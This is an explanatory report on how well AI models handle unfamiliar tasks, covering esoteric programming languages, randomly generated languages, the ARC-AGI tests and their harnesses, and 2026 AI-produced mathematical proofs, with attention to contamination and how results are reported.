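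The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and in JavaScript, but no model solved more than nine (11.2%) in any of the esoteric languages. GPT-5.4 got that score in Befunge-98, a language whose instructions lie on a grid and can run in any direction, and all nine problems were from the easiest quarter. No model solved any problems in Whitespace, where only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning. Three worked examples in the prompt made almost no difference, in contrast to GPT-4's improvement in base 9. Sharma and Chopra report an average gain of 0.8 points, but the scores in their table give only about 0.25.

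They attribute the gap to unfamiliarity, since GitHub, the main site for sharing code, has at least 340 times as many projects labelled as Python as projects labelled as any of the five languages. But they acknowledge that the languages are also hard by design. Anything written in Python can in principle be written in Brainfuck, but Brainfuck has only eight commands, which do little more than move along a row of memory cells and add or subtract one, so a program that is one line in Python can need several nested loops.

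Rarity alone does not explain the differences in scores between languages either. GitHub has 86 projects labelled as Befunge-98 and 125 labelled as Whitespace, yet the models did best in Befunge-98 and solved nothing in Whitespace. Something about the languages themselves must matter, perhaps that a Whitespace program is invisible on the page. GPT-5.4 also failed in different ways in different languages. Most of its Brainfuck and Befunge-98 programs were valid, but many did the wrong thing. In the other three languages, 70% to 100% of its attempts were not valid programs.

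Some of the difficulty also comes from the harness. In one set-up, the models could run their programs, see the errors and try again up to five times, which raised GPT-5.4's score in Befunge-98 from 2.5% to 11.2%. But the models could only submit program text in the target language. A human programmer who had to write 80 programs in Brainfuck would probably first write a translator from an ordinary language into Brainfuck, and an agent with a computer could attempt the same. The results therefore show that these models, which came out before GPT-6 Astra, were very poor at writing such programs directly, but they are much weaker evidence about whether an agent could produce working programs by other means.

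### Randomly generated languages

Even an obscure programming language has a manual that a model may have seen in training. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama, 2025) uses randomly generated rules to create tasks that are both unfamiliar and very simple. Each rule reads a string of the letters a, b and c and outputs 0 or 1 after every letter. It has three states and no other memory. For example, a rule might output 1 whenever the number of a's so far is even, so "abca" would give 0, 0, 0, 1. The model sees 30 letters and the first 29 outputs, and has to predict the last output.

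Gupta and colleagues compared the models with a crude program that looks at the last few symbols, finds where the same symbols appeared earlier, and predicts whatever followed them. The program was right 93.5% of the time when it matched five symbols. GPT-5 was right 83.6% of the time, and none of the other models beat the program either. The researchers conclude that language models have learned particular languages but "not a general theory of language".

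Another result suggests the narrower conclusion that GPT-5 could work out the particular rule, but only after being told what kind of rule to look for. When it was told that a three-state machine had produced the outputs, its accuracy rose to 96.7%. An exhaustive search through all possible three-state machines gets 96.4%, so GPT-5 did about as well as possible. It did equally well when the prompt described the machine as a house with three rooms and red or green walls.

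Every learner needs built-in preferences, and the exhaustive search does well because its designers restricted it to the right kind of rule. The crude program also benefits from its designers' knowledge of what the data looked like. Even so, a model that judges simple patterns well should have matched it, and in a novel situation nobody may be able to tell the model what kind of rule applies.

The hint did not always work. In a second task, the models saw 30 strings that a rule accepted and had to complete a new one. The story about rooms raised GPT-5's score from 77.9% to 87.5%, still below the crude program's 91.7%. The formal description of the machine lowered it to 66.0%. GPT-5's scores are imprecise because they come from only 30 random languages, but a 21.5-point gap is large for two descriptions that are logically equivalent.

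### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on increasingly large versions of some puzzles without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. The models solved the small versions, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. The researchers took this as evidence of a basic limit on how these models reason.

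Critics answered that some of the puzzles had no solution. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people have to cross by boat without breaking rules about who may be left with whom. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. They also pointed out that some solutions were too long for the models to write. A tower of n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten discs and more than a million for twenty. At ten tokens per move, the solution for twenty discs would take over ten million tokens, far beyond the output limit.

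These objections rule out the largest puzzles as evidence, but they do not explain all the failures. The models also failed on some river crossings with only three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves, and on towers whose solutions would have fitted within the limit. On the remaining evidence, reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out a long procedure by writing down every step, and they sometimes failed at short ones.

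Isolated mistakes alone could cause the sudden collapse, so it reveals less than it seems to. If the grader accepts only a perfect solution, a model with an independent 99.9% chance of getting each move right would solve a tower of seven discs (127 moves) 88% of the time, one of ten discs 36% of the time, and one of twelve discs (4,095 moves) less than 2% of the time. This accumulation of errors resembles the failures of length generalisation in small models, although a model's accuracy on each move may also fall as it loses track of the position.

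A few lines of code can print the moves for a tower of any height, so a model that can write and run a program doesn't have to list them itself. A test without tools therefore underestimates how well the model can solve the puzzle. But the restriction makes sense if the test is meant to measure whether the model can follow a procedure for a thousand steps, which is closer to what an agent has to do when no program can do the job for it.

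### Why the drop needs a human comparison

People also do worse when a familiar task changes. Most adults would be slower and less accurate at adding in base 9, and no one would conclude that they had only memorised addition. One way to allow for this is to give people both versions and subtract their drop from the model's:

excess drop = (model's usual score − model's changed score) − (people's usual score − people's changed score)

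GPT-4's score fell by 59.6 points when the sums changed from base 10 to base 9. If people's scores on the same sums fell from 97% to 77% (hypothetical figures), 20 points of GPT-4's drop would reflect the difficulty of the change, and the other 39.6 would be evidence of something particular to the model.

The result would depend on who the people were and how long they had. Wu and colleagues expect that people might do worse under time pressure but not with ample time to think, though they did not test this. Mirzadeh and colleagues say that the scores of a schoolchild who understood the mathematics would not vary so much when only the names change, but they did not test this either. Of the studies of school mathematics, Zhang and colleagues' has the best control, because people attempted both sets of problems under the same conditions. It also found some of the smallest drops.

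A steady score does not prove that a model has a general method, because the model may have been trained on the changed version too. Wu and colleagues chose base 9 because it is less common, not because it was absent from the training data, and they say that their tests may overestimate how well models perform under entirely new conditions. A model can also undo some changes. If a logic puzzle replaces dogs with headphones, the model can put the dogs back and solve the familiar version.

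This problem grows once researchers publish a test, because developers can then train on close variants of it. Zhang and colleagues committed to releasing their private problems by June 2025. A high score from a current model on any of these tests may therefore reflect a more general ability or just more practice on similar problems.

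## Puzzles and games made to be new: the ARC-AGI tests

Every task in the ARC-AGI tests is invented from scratch, and official scores are based on tasks that stay private. This is meant to stop developers from training on close variants. The tests also use no language or specialist facts, so a model can't make up for slow learning with knowledge from its training data. Chollet released the first version in 2019 alongside his definition of intelligence. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026.

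### The grid puzzles

An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle usually shows two to six pairs of coloured grids, none larger than 30 cells by 30. In each pair, a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver must apply the same rule to a new grid. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) gives typical rules, such as moving objects as if by gravity or removing everything except the largest shape.

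Here is a made-up gravity puzzle in which every grid has four rows. In one example, a red cell moves from the second row to the bottom row, so the rule could be "move down two rows" or "fall to the bottom". In another, a blue cell moves three rows down, from the top row to the bottom, so only "fall to the bottom" still fits. The new grid has two cells in the same column, yellow in the top row and green in the third. Neither example covers this case, but most people would say that green falls to the bottom row and yellow lands on top of it, because solid objects don't pass through each other. The ARC-AGI puzzles are meant to require no prior knowledge beyond assumptions like this about objects, simple geometry and the like, which the test's makers call Core Knowledge priors.

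ARC-AGI-2 kept the format but made the rules harder, for example by requiring solvers to apply several in sequence. According to ARC Prize's technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people take an average of about 30 seconds to solve a puzzle from the first version and about 300 seconds to solve one from ARC-AGI-2.

Scores in the open competitions stayed low for years. The winner in 2020 solved about 20% of the private puzzles, using a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024, entrants reached 53.5% with test-time training, which adjusts a model's weights on a puzzle's own examples before it answers. The winner of the 2025 competition, which used ARC-AGI-2, scored 24%. A year later, four teams passed 85% and the best scored 91.25%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). Commercial models had already reached that level. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, the blogger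 Alberto puts the model above 90% on both versions of the test in July 2026.

### Learning the format of a puzzle

ARC Prize does not believe these gains come only from better reasoning. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it sent the grids as arrays of whole numbers, with no mention of ARC-AGI or colours. In its reasoning, the model still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC-AGI uses for those numbers. *ARC-AGI-3* takes this as strong evidence that ARC-AGI data was well represented in the model's training.

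The colours show that the model knew the format, but not that it had seen the private puzzles. It could have learned the colour code from the public puzzles, which had been online since 2019, and from what people had written about them. Knowing the format may still help, since a model that recognises the type of puzzle has a good idea of which rules to try.

Developers can also go much further, deliberately or not. A model can write new puzzles in the same style, solve them and check its answers with a program. The developer can then train the model on the reasoning that succeeded. *ARC-AGI-3* says that this loop can scale to millions of puzzles, enough to cover the likely rules so densely that a model hardly needs to adapt during the test. ARC Prize believes that something like this has happened with the leading reasoning models, but it has no access to their training data.

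Cognizant, a technology company, trained a very small transformer, with 75 million weights, from scratch on ARC data alone, including altered copies of the training examples. After little more than four hours on one graphics processor, it solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, with two attempts at each. The model had no other training, so a high score on ARC-AGI-1 can come from specialised practice and is not evidence of broad competence. The same model solved only about 17% of ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format. This fits the small-model experiments, where practice carried over to new examples of familiar rules much better than to rules that combined more steps.

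### A game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with simple video games. The model sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press one of five keys, undo its last action or click on a cell. Each game offers only some of these actions. The game waits for the model to act, so quick reactions don't matter. Nobody tells the model what the keys do or how to win, so it has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it.

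In a level invented here as an example, the first frame contains a red square, a white ring, and a wall between them. A purple block fills the only gap in the wall. An orange patch and a loose grey block are on the same side as the red square.

1. The player presses the first key and the red square moves up one cell. The keys probably control the red square.
2. The player tries the other keys, finds the one that moves right, and walks the square into the purple block. Nothing happens, so the purple block is solid.
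3. The player steps on the orange patch and the purple block vanishes.
4. The player walks towards the gap, but the purple block returns as soon as the square leaves the patch. Something has to stay on the patch.
5. The player pushes the grey block onto the patch, and the gap stays open.
6. The player walks through the gap to the white ring, and the level ends. Reaching the ring was the goal.

After step 4 the player knows how the gap works but still has to use that knowledge to get through it. A later level might have two gaps and only one grey block. In the real games, each of which has at least six levels, the first level is an easy tutorial and later levels combine what the player has learned. (The designers would also reject this level, since patches that open doors are common in existing games.)

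The designers also checked that their games differed from one another. If a single program could solve two games and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar. For example, if each game's solution took 300 lines, a 300-line program that solved both would suggest that the games were too similar. The designers also ran players that pressed keys at random for up to a million steps, to make sure that nobody could get past the tutorial by luck.

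Even with these checks, the games resemble others that a developer could train a model on. They all have a grid, a small set of controls, a progression of levels and a hidden goal. A model that had practised on thousands of such games would have useful expectations about these features, even if every rule were new.

*Schema* (2026), which describes an agent that writes a program to represent each game's rules, counts 25 public games with a total of 183 levels. Another 55 games are semi-private, meaning only the organisers run tests on them, and 55 more are reserved for the open competition.

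### How ARC-AGI-3 scores a model

The score combines how far the model gets with how many actions it takes. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and a model completes the level in a larger number, a, its score for that level is:

level score = (h / a)²

With a baseline of 10 actions, a model that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. A model that doesn't finish a level scores nothing for it. If the model fails and tries again, the actions from both attempts count. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) notes that restarting a level also counts as an action. Later levels carry more weight, and the final score is the average over all games.

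Squaring the ratio penalises a model for trying things until something works. That approach did comparatively well in an earlier trial of the format, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition*, which used three private games in July and August 2025. The winning agent, StochasticGoose, completed 18 levels and scored 12.58%. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) describes it as an image-recognition network trained by reinforcement learning, not a language model.

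A model could score 7.8% by finishing every level with about 3.6 times as many actions as a human, or by matching people on the early levels and then getting stuck. The score is therefore not the percentage of games the model solved. A user might care a great deal about the difference, because only the slower model finishes the games.

The human baseline has also changed. According to The Decoder, it was the second-best result among ten players at the launch in March. By November, *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) described it as the upper median, which is the higher of the two middle values when the number of players is even. If ten people finish a level in 10, 12, 14, 15, 17, 20, 22, 25, 30 and 40 actions, the second-best result is 12 and the upper median is 20. A model that takes 24 actions would score 25% against the first baseline and 69% against the second.

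The choice of baseline also helps explain some conflicting claims about how well people do. ARC Prize says humans can solve all the games, and Alberto says they reliably score above 90%. But OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs of human play that the average tester scored 48%. OpenAI had an interest in a low figure, but it is plausible, because someone who finished every level with 44% more actions than the baseline would score 48%.

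The score counts only actions in the game, so a model can write thousands of words of reasoning before each key press without losing credit. *ARC-AGI-3* defends this as a way to compare people and machines on one scale. But the claim that a model learns "as efficiently as a human" then refers only to the number of moves. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost about $18,800, or roughly $340 a game, while people finish most of the games in a few minutes.

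### The scores from March to December 2026

ARC Prize uses two harnesses. The Standard harness works the same way for every company's model and lets the model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long histories (compaction). The table shows scores in percent. Scores from before September come from the official harness of the time.

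| Date | Model | Official or Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | under 1 | – |
| By May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43 | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | – |

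The December figures come from results the foundation released on 4 December, as reported by Faisal. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100% with any harness, but Claude Fable 5.2 scored about 11 points higher than it with the Standard one. A model's score depends on how well the harness suits it, so neither ranking is simply the correct one.

A change of baseline can't account for much of this rise. In the made-up example above, the more lenient baseline less than tripled the score, while the score of OpenAI's best model with the official or Standard harness rose more than a hundredfold between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

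### How the harness affects memory

In July, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol had scored so badly. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and insights behind them. It had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Each frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, at most 42 frames would fit. In a long game, the model could no longer see the results of its first experiments.

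OpenAI then ran the model, with its weights unchanged, on the 25 public games, preserving its reasoning and summarising its older history instead of deleting it. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. It also completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

OpenAI argues that these settings are a fairer test because ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex already use them. The human comparison supports this, since the human testers could remember their plans between moves. But a harness adapted to one company's model makes it harder to compare models from different companies. The Decoder reports that Chollet accepts this "potential parity issue" as long as the settings and costs are clear. The official scores may not have been comparable either, since part of the dispute was whether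 the interface ARC Prize used for OpenAI's model lacked features that Anthropic's already offered.

OpenAI's score of 38.3% came from the public games. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on those games with the official harness, compared with an official result of 7.8%, so the public games were either easier for the model or more familiar to it. The 38.3% therefore did not show that OpenAI's model was better than Opus 5, which scored 30.2%, although the headlines presented it that way.

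In ARC Prize's results for Astra, the effect of more reasoning also depended on the model's memory. With the Standard harness, raising the reasoning effort from medium to the maximum increased the score from 38.6% to 62.7%. It also reduced the cost from about $48,000 to $26,000, because the model needed fewer actions. With the Provider Adapter, the score was above 98% at both settings. One likely explanation is that a model working from its own notes has to reconstruct much of its understanding before each move, and more reasoning helps it do so, while a model that still has its earlier reasoning can continue from there.

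Some harnesses also contain their engineers' knowledge of a particular game. The Decoder describes a hand-built harness that scored 97.1% on a known game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Testing on the public games alone could not have shown this difference.

### Why models failed and what Astra did differently

In an analysis published in May, ARC Prize studied 160 replays of GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7, along with the models' written reasoning. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that ARC Prize attributed the models' scores of below 1% to systematic reasoning errors. OpenAI examined GPT-5.6 Sol in the same way and also saw it spend a long time on each action while making little progress, but attributed much of this to the harness.

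Both explanations are probably partly right. If a model forgets why it rejected a theory, it may adopt the theory again, which would look like poor reasoning even though the cause was poor memory. But even with its memory preserved, GPT-5.6 Sol earned only 38.3% of the available credit, below OpenAI's own estimate for the average human tester.

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* suggests instead that scores depend on perception, not planning. ARC Prize intended the opposite and made the games turn-based so that perception would matter less. But people see a coloured picture, while the models in OpenAI's tests received each frame as text, so they had to compare two arrays of 4,096 numbers to notice that a shape had rotated. If this is the main obstacle, the early scores understated how well models could plan, and some of the later gains may have come from better grid reading,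 which practice on the older ARC puzzles would improve.

ARC Prize found that, while playing, GPT-6 Astra wrote game mechanics as logical statements and created a shorthand for tracking the game's state and planning moves. In the invented level, such a note might read "gap open if patch covered; grey can cover". A rule like this applies to situations the model has not met yet, so the model can plan a whole route without testing each step. The rule is also short, which matters when the harness keeps only the notes. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

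These notes are good evidence that the model learned the rules during play. The semi-private games' rules were not in any public source, and the model's actions matched its notes closely enough to win. The notes do not show where the model got the habit of writing them. It could have learned this from reinforcement learning on thousands of other games, or from years' worth of ordinary programming tasks.

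### The open competition

The annual ARC Prize competition tests what people can achieve with limited computing power. In the 2026 contest on ARC-AGI-3, entrants' systems could run for at most nine hours on one graphics processor without internet access, so they could not call commercial models. At a mid-year milestone, ARC Prize rewarded a team from Tufa Labs that had put a light harness around Qwen 3.6, an open model with 27 billion weights. Elaborate hand-crafted tools had hurt performance.

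Tufa Labs also won the final, with 72.56%. According to the runner-up's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, 4,923 teams competed, the runner-up finished 1.40 points behind Tufa Labs, and NVIDIA's team finished another 11.86 points back. The $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 remains unclaimed.

These scores come from hidden games and offline systems, so they can't be due to leaked games or a very large commercial model. But the winning score can't be compared directly with GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% on the Standard harness, because the games were different and the entrants had months to use the public games to adapt their systems to this type of game. Like Cognizant's small model, the entries show that systems built for a particular kind of task can do well on new examples of it without the breadth of the leading models.

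Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and co-authors won first place in the competition's paper track with a method that gives a model a complete record of what it has seen and done, which it can search with code. This goes further than preserving reasoning or writing notes, because the model doesn't have to decide in advance which details will matter.

### Adaptation, practice or memory

The rise in scores from under 1% to nearly 100% could reflect better adaptation to new situations, training on similar games, or better memory software. All three could have contributed, so the useful question is how much each did.

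The effect of memory software is the easiest to measure because researchers can change the software without changing the model. Two models were tested with and without preserved reasoning, which allows a rough estimate. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% without it and 38.3% with it, while GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9%. Starting from Sol's lower score, adding preserved reasoning first gains 25 points, and switching to Astra then gains about 62. Switching to Astra first gains 49 points, and adding preserved reasoning then gains 37. In either order, the change of model accounts for more of the gain. The estimate is rough because OpenAI tested Sol on the public games with its own version of the settings, while ARC Prize tested Astra on the semi-private games. Testing every model with and without preserved reasoning on the same games would give a much better estimate.

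Even a gain that depends on the harness may partly reflect the model's own ability. If an old model gains little from a better memory and a new one gains a lot, the new model must be better at using that memory. But nobody knows how much preserved reasoning would have helped GPT-5.5, which could hardly play at all.

Separating adaptation from practice is much harder. The evidence for practice is circumstantial. Gemini 3 knew the colours of the older puzzles, companies can generate similar games as easily as similar puzzles, and scores rose steeply in the months after the public games appeared. But models were improving quickly at many other things in the same months, including OpenAI's example of Slay the Spire 2, a commercial card game released after GPT-5.6 Sol's training data ended. (That game was a sequel, so it was not entirely unfamiliar either.)

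Reasoning models also mastered the games faster than the foundation's theory of them suggested. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation argued that these models succeed where they have enough knowledge of a field and can get exact feedback, so their ability to reason is tied to what they know. It designed the games to require almost no knowledge and to give almost no feedback except when a level ends. Less than six months later, Astra had nearly solved them. Either reasoning models can do more without specific knowledge than the foundation thought, or developers had supplied the missing knowledge by training on similar games.

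OpenAI could largely settle this by disclosing how many grid games it used in the model's reinforcement learning. A stronger test would be to train a second version of the model without those games and compare the two, as researchers do with small models. If the second version did nearly as well, most of its skill would have carried over from other kinds of training.

Outsiders could make games of the same difficulty in an unfamiliar format, such as a network of points described in words, where each move changes the links between them. If the model's score fell much more than the scores of people who played both kinds of game, its earlier success must have depended heavily on practice with grids. A small difference between the model's drop and theirs would be evidence of general adaptation, particularly if the designers made the games after the model's training had ended and used each game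 only once.

First levels may also show whether a model starts with useful expectations about a game. Even a very intelligent player has to use some actions to find out what unfamiliar keys do. If a model regularly needed fewer exploratory moves than the best human players, it would probably have started with good guesses about how such games work. Astra's advantage over the median player on 96% of levels could come from such guesses, but it could also come from better planning once the model knows the rules.

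The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it will address an "invention gap" with tasks that require new ideas. A low score on it would not show that the success on ARC-AGI-3 came from practice, because a model might adapt well to unfamiliar rules and still be poor at inventing ideas.

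## Unsolved problems and unpublished research questions

A model can't have memorised the solution to an unsolved mathematical problem, because nobody has found one. This makes novelty easier to argue for than it was with the ARC-AGI games, whose designers had to argue that the games resembled nothing in a model's training data. But a new solution may still contain only old ideas. In a 2026 lecture, the mathematician Terence Tao described a spectrum of contamination. At one end, the model reproduces a solution already in the literature. Towards the other, it recombines known techniques in ways that can amount to real research.

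A problem may also be open only because few people have tried it. Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects the problems posed by the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős. Adamczewski and Bloom say in *FrontierMath Erdős* that many of the Erdős problems that AI solved were obscure until the website popularised them, and that solving them took only straightforward changes to well-known methods.

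Another reason AI companies' announcements are hard to interpret is that companies tend to report successes and not failures. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results from an internal version of Astra. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, noted that OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each result but did not say how many other problems it had tried. At $2,000 per problem, the ten successes would have cost an average of $4,000 each if OpenAI had tried 20 problems, and $400,000 each if it had tried 2,000. Scientific American also reported that, according to experts, two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, although OpenAI had said there had been no progress on the problems for at least a decade.

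### FrontierMath Erdős

Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, built a test to avoid most of these weaknesses. From the 652 problems on his site that were still open in August 2026, Bloom chose the 68 that would each deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a human solved it. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), he estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre.

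The models had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a small program, the kernel, checks that every step follows from the axioms. They could either prove or disprove each conjecture. They worked without human help or internet access, but had an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers. Each model had one attempt at each problem, which ended after $300 of computing or 72 hours.

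A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra also disproved a third conjecture in the same run, but Adamczewski and Bloom didn't count it. Their software had calculated costs using GPT-5.6 Sol's prices because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's, which turned out to be about twice as high. At the correct prices, the third solution cost $405.

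Epoch then gave Astra further attempts, some with larger budgets or a different set-up. Across all attempts it solved five problems at least once.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Every success on problems 74 and 126 cost less than $300, and every success on the other three cost more. Astra's score of two was therefore probably not due to luck, but it depended on the cost limit. With a limit of $700, a single attempt at each problem could have given any score from two to five.

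The fixed set of problems also makes the failures visible. Epoch made 172 attempts at 56 of the other 63 problems, and all of them failed. All the attempts, including the successful ones, cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved, compared with about $10,000 in the benchmark run. The five solutions themselves cost a few hundred dollars each, so reporting only those would have given a very different impression.

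The zeros for the other models are less informative, since each had only one attempt per problem. But they failed on two problems that Astra solved every time, so Astra was probably better at those. A dollar limit also gives an expensive model fewer tokens than a cheap one. And a model may find a correct argument but reach the limit while translating it into Lean. When an OpenAI model disproved another of Erdős's conjectures in May, the written proof took 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the proof relied on.

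Astra probably didn't copy its answers from an overlooked paper. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think the six disproofs of problem 74 contain three distinct arguments, and the four proofs of problem 126 also contain three. A model reproducing a single existing solution would be more likely to give the same argument each time.

The set is already becoming less useful for testing future models. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many of them by an unreleased OpenAI model. Epoch can exclude the solved problems when it tests models whose training data is recent enough to contain the solutions.

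### A short proof of a conjecture from 1962

Problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture, shows how a new solution can use existing methods. It concerns networks, such as people linked by friendships. A tree is a connected network with no loops, such as a chain of four people or one person with three friends. The conjecture is that if n people have more than (k − 2)n/2 friendships, their network contains every possible tree of k people, for any k up to n.

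With ten people and trees of four people, the limit is ten friendships. Ten people in a ring have exactly ten friendships, and nobody has three friends. Any arrangement of eleven friendships must contain both a chain of four people and somebody with three friends. Mathematicians could easily prove the result for networks with twice as many friendships, and had proved the full conjecture in many special cases.

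Adamczewski and Bloom summarise Astra's proof, which counts the same quantity in two ways. The quantity is the number of friends of the person at the front of a line, added up over every possible order of the n people. Each person is at the front of (n − 1)! orders. Each friendship involves two people, so if there are m friendships, everyone's numbers of friends add up to 2m. The total is therefore 2m(n − 1)!.

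Now suppose nobody has three friends. Each order then adds at most 2 to the count, and there are n! orders, so the total is at most 2n!. Comparing the two results gives m ≤ n, which is the conjecture's limit for k = 4.

This tree is an easy case. For a general tree of k people, Astra proved by induction (building up from smaller trees) that the total is at most (k − 2)n! + C. Here C counts the cases in which the people from the front of the line up to the counted friend contain a copy of the tree that starts from the front person. If the network has no copy of the tree, C is zero, so:

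2m(n − 1)! ≤ (k − 2)n!, and therefore m ≤ (k − 2)n/2

Counting in two ways and induction are standard tools. The new parts appear to be the choice of what to count and an inequality that works for every tree. Specialists had missed the proof for 64 years, and Bloom calls it "surprisingly short and elegant". It is strong evidence that a model can combine familiar methods in a way nobody had found, but it did not require a new theory. Astra's proof of problem 571, which Bloom considers the hardest of the five, might contain more that is new, but experts have yet to work out how it relates to earlier research.

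### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and the October release

The companies' own claims concern more famous problems. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a solution to one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can develop a singularity (a point where the solution stops being smooth) in finite time. According to OpenAI's proof, it can. The work took 88 hours and 10,000 agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026).

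OpenAI published a paper and a Lean version of its proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge compared the two and found they don't match. Hansen believes the Lean code represents a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The theorem is therefore probably proved, but the Lean code does not verify the argument in the paper.

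How independently the model found its proof is also disputed. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, an academic with a collaborator at Anthropic suggested that OpenAI's model may have used results he had not yet published. OpenAI denies this. A problem's open status shows only that no complete solution has been published, so it cannot settle such a dispute.

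On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result. Nobody outside their team had checked it when the Hindustan Times published *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* later that month.

In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts containing 372 groups of results from an unreleased model. This time it said how many problems the model had received, about 4,000, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. That is about nine groups of results per 100 problems, though this isn't quite a success rate because some results are only partial progress and a group may cover several problems. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Nearly all the results came from one agent answering one prompt, so human guidance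 during the work explains little of the success.

Many of these proofs have Lean versions. McBurnett (2026) reports in *After the heroes* that he downloaded and checked all the Lean versions OpenAI provided and found them internally consistent, though he doesn't claim to understand them. Such a check cannot show that the accompanying paper contains the same argument, as the Navier–Stokes case illustrates. For results without a Lean version, readers have to check the argument themselves.

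On 26 October OpenAI claimed that a model had solved part of another Millennium problem by proving that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense. Outsiders cannot check this claim at all, because OpenAI has withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Also on 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with an internal version of Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from those at the negative even numbers, have real part ½. The zeros determine how far the number of primes below a given value strays from a standard estimate. Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines of Lean.

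Independent checks support this result more strongly than any of OpenAI's claims. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day, certifies that the formal statement expresses the hypothesis correctly, that the code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that the proof is valid. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof.

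Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that two independent checkers also accepted a generalised version for a family of related functions. He ran the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming tool, but published the files so that others could repeat them. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Clay Institute had not decided by December whether to award its prize, and the mathematician James Maynard said that no human yet fully understood the proof.

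It is therefore too early to say how new the proof's ideas are. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the proof into one hard estimate about primes and two well-understood steps that derive the hypothesis from it. The estimate uses existing advanced tools from number theory in a long and elaborate construction. In March, Tao had said that such a problem would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, says that as far as mathematicians can yet tell, no new type was needed. He compares Claude's approach to a chess computer searching deeper than any human could, though he notes that he is not a mathematician.

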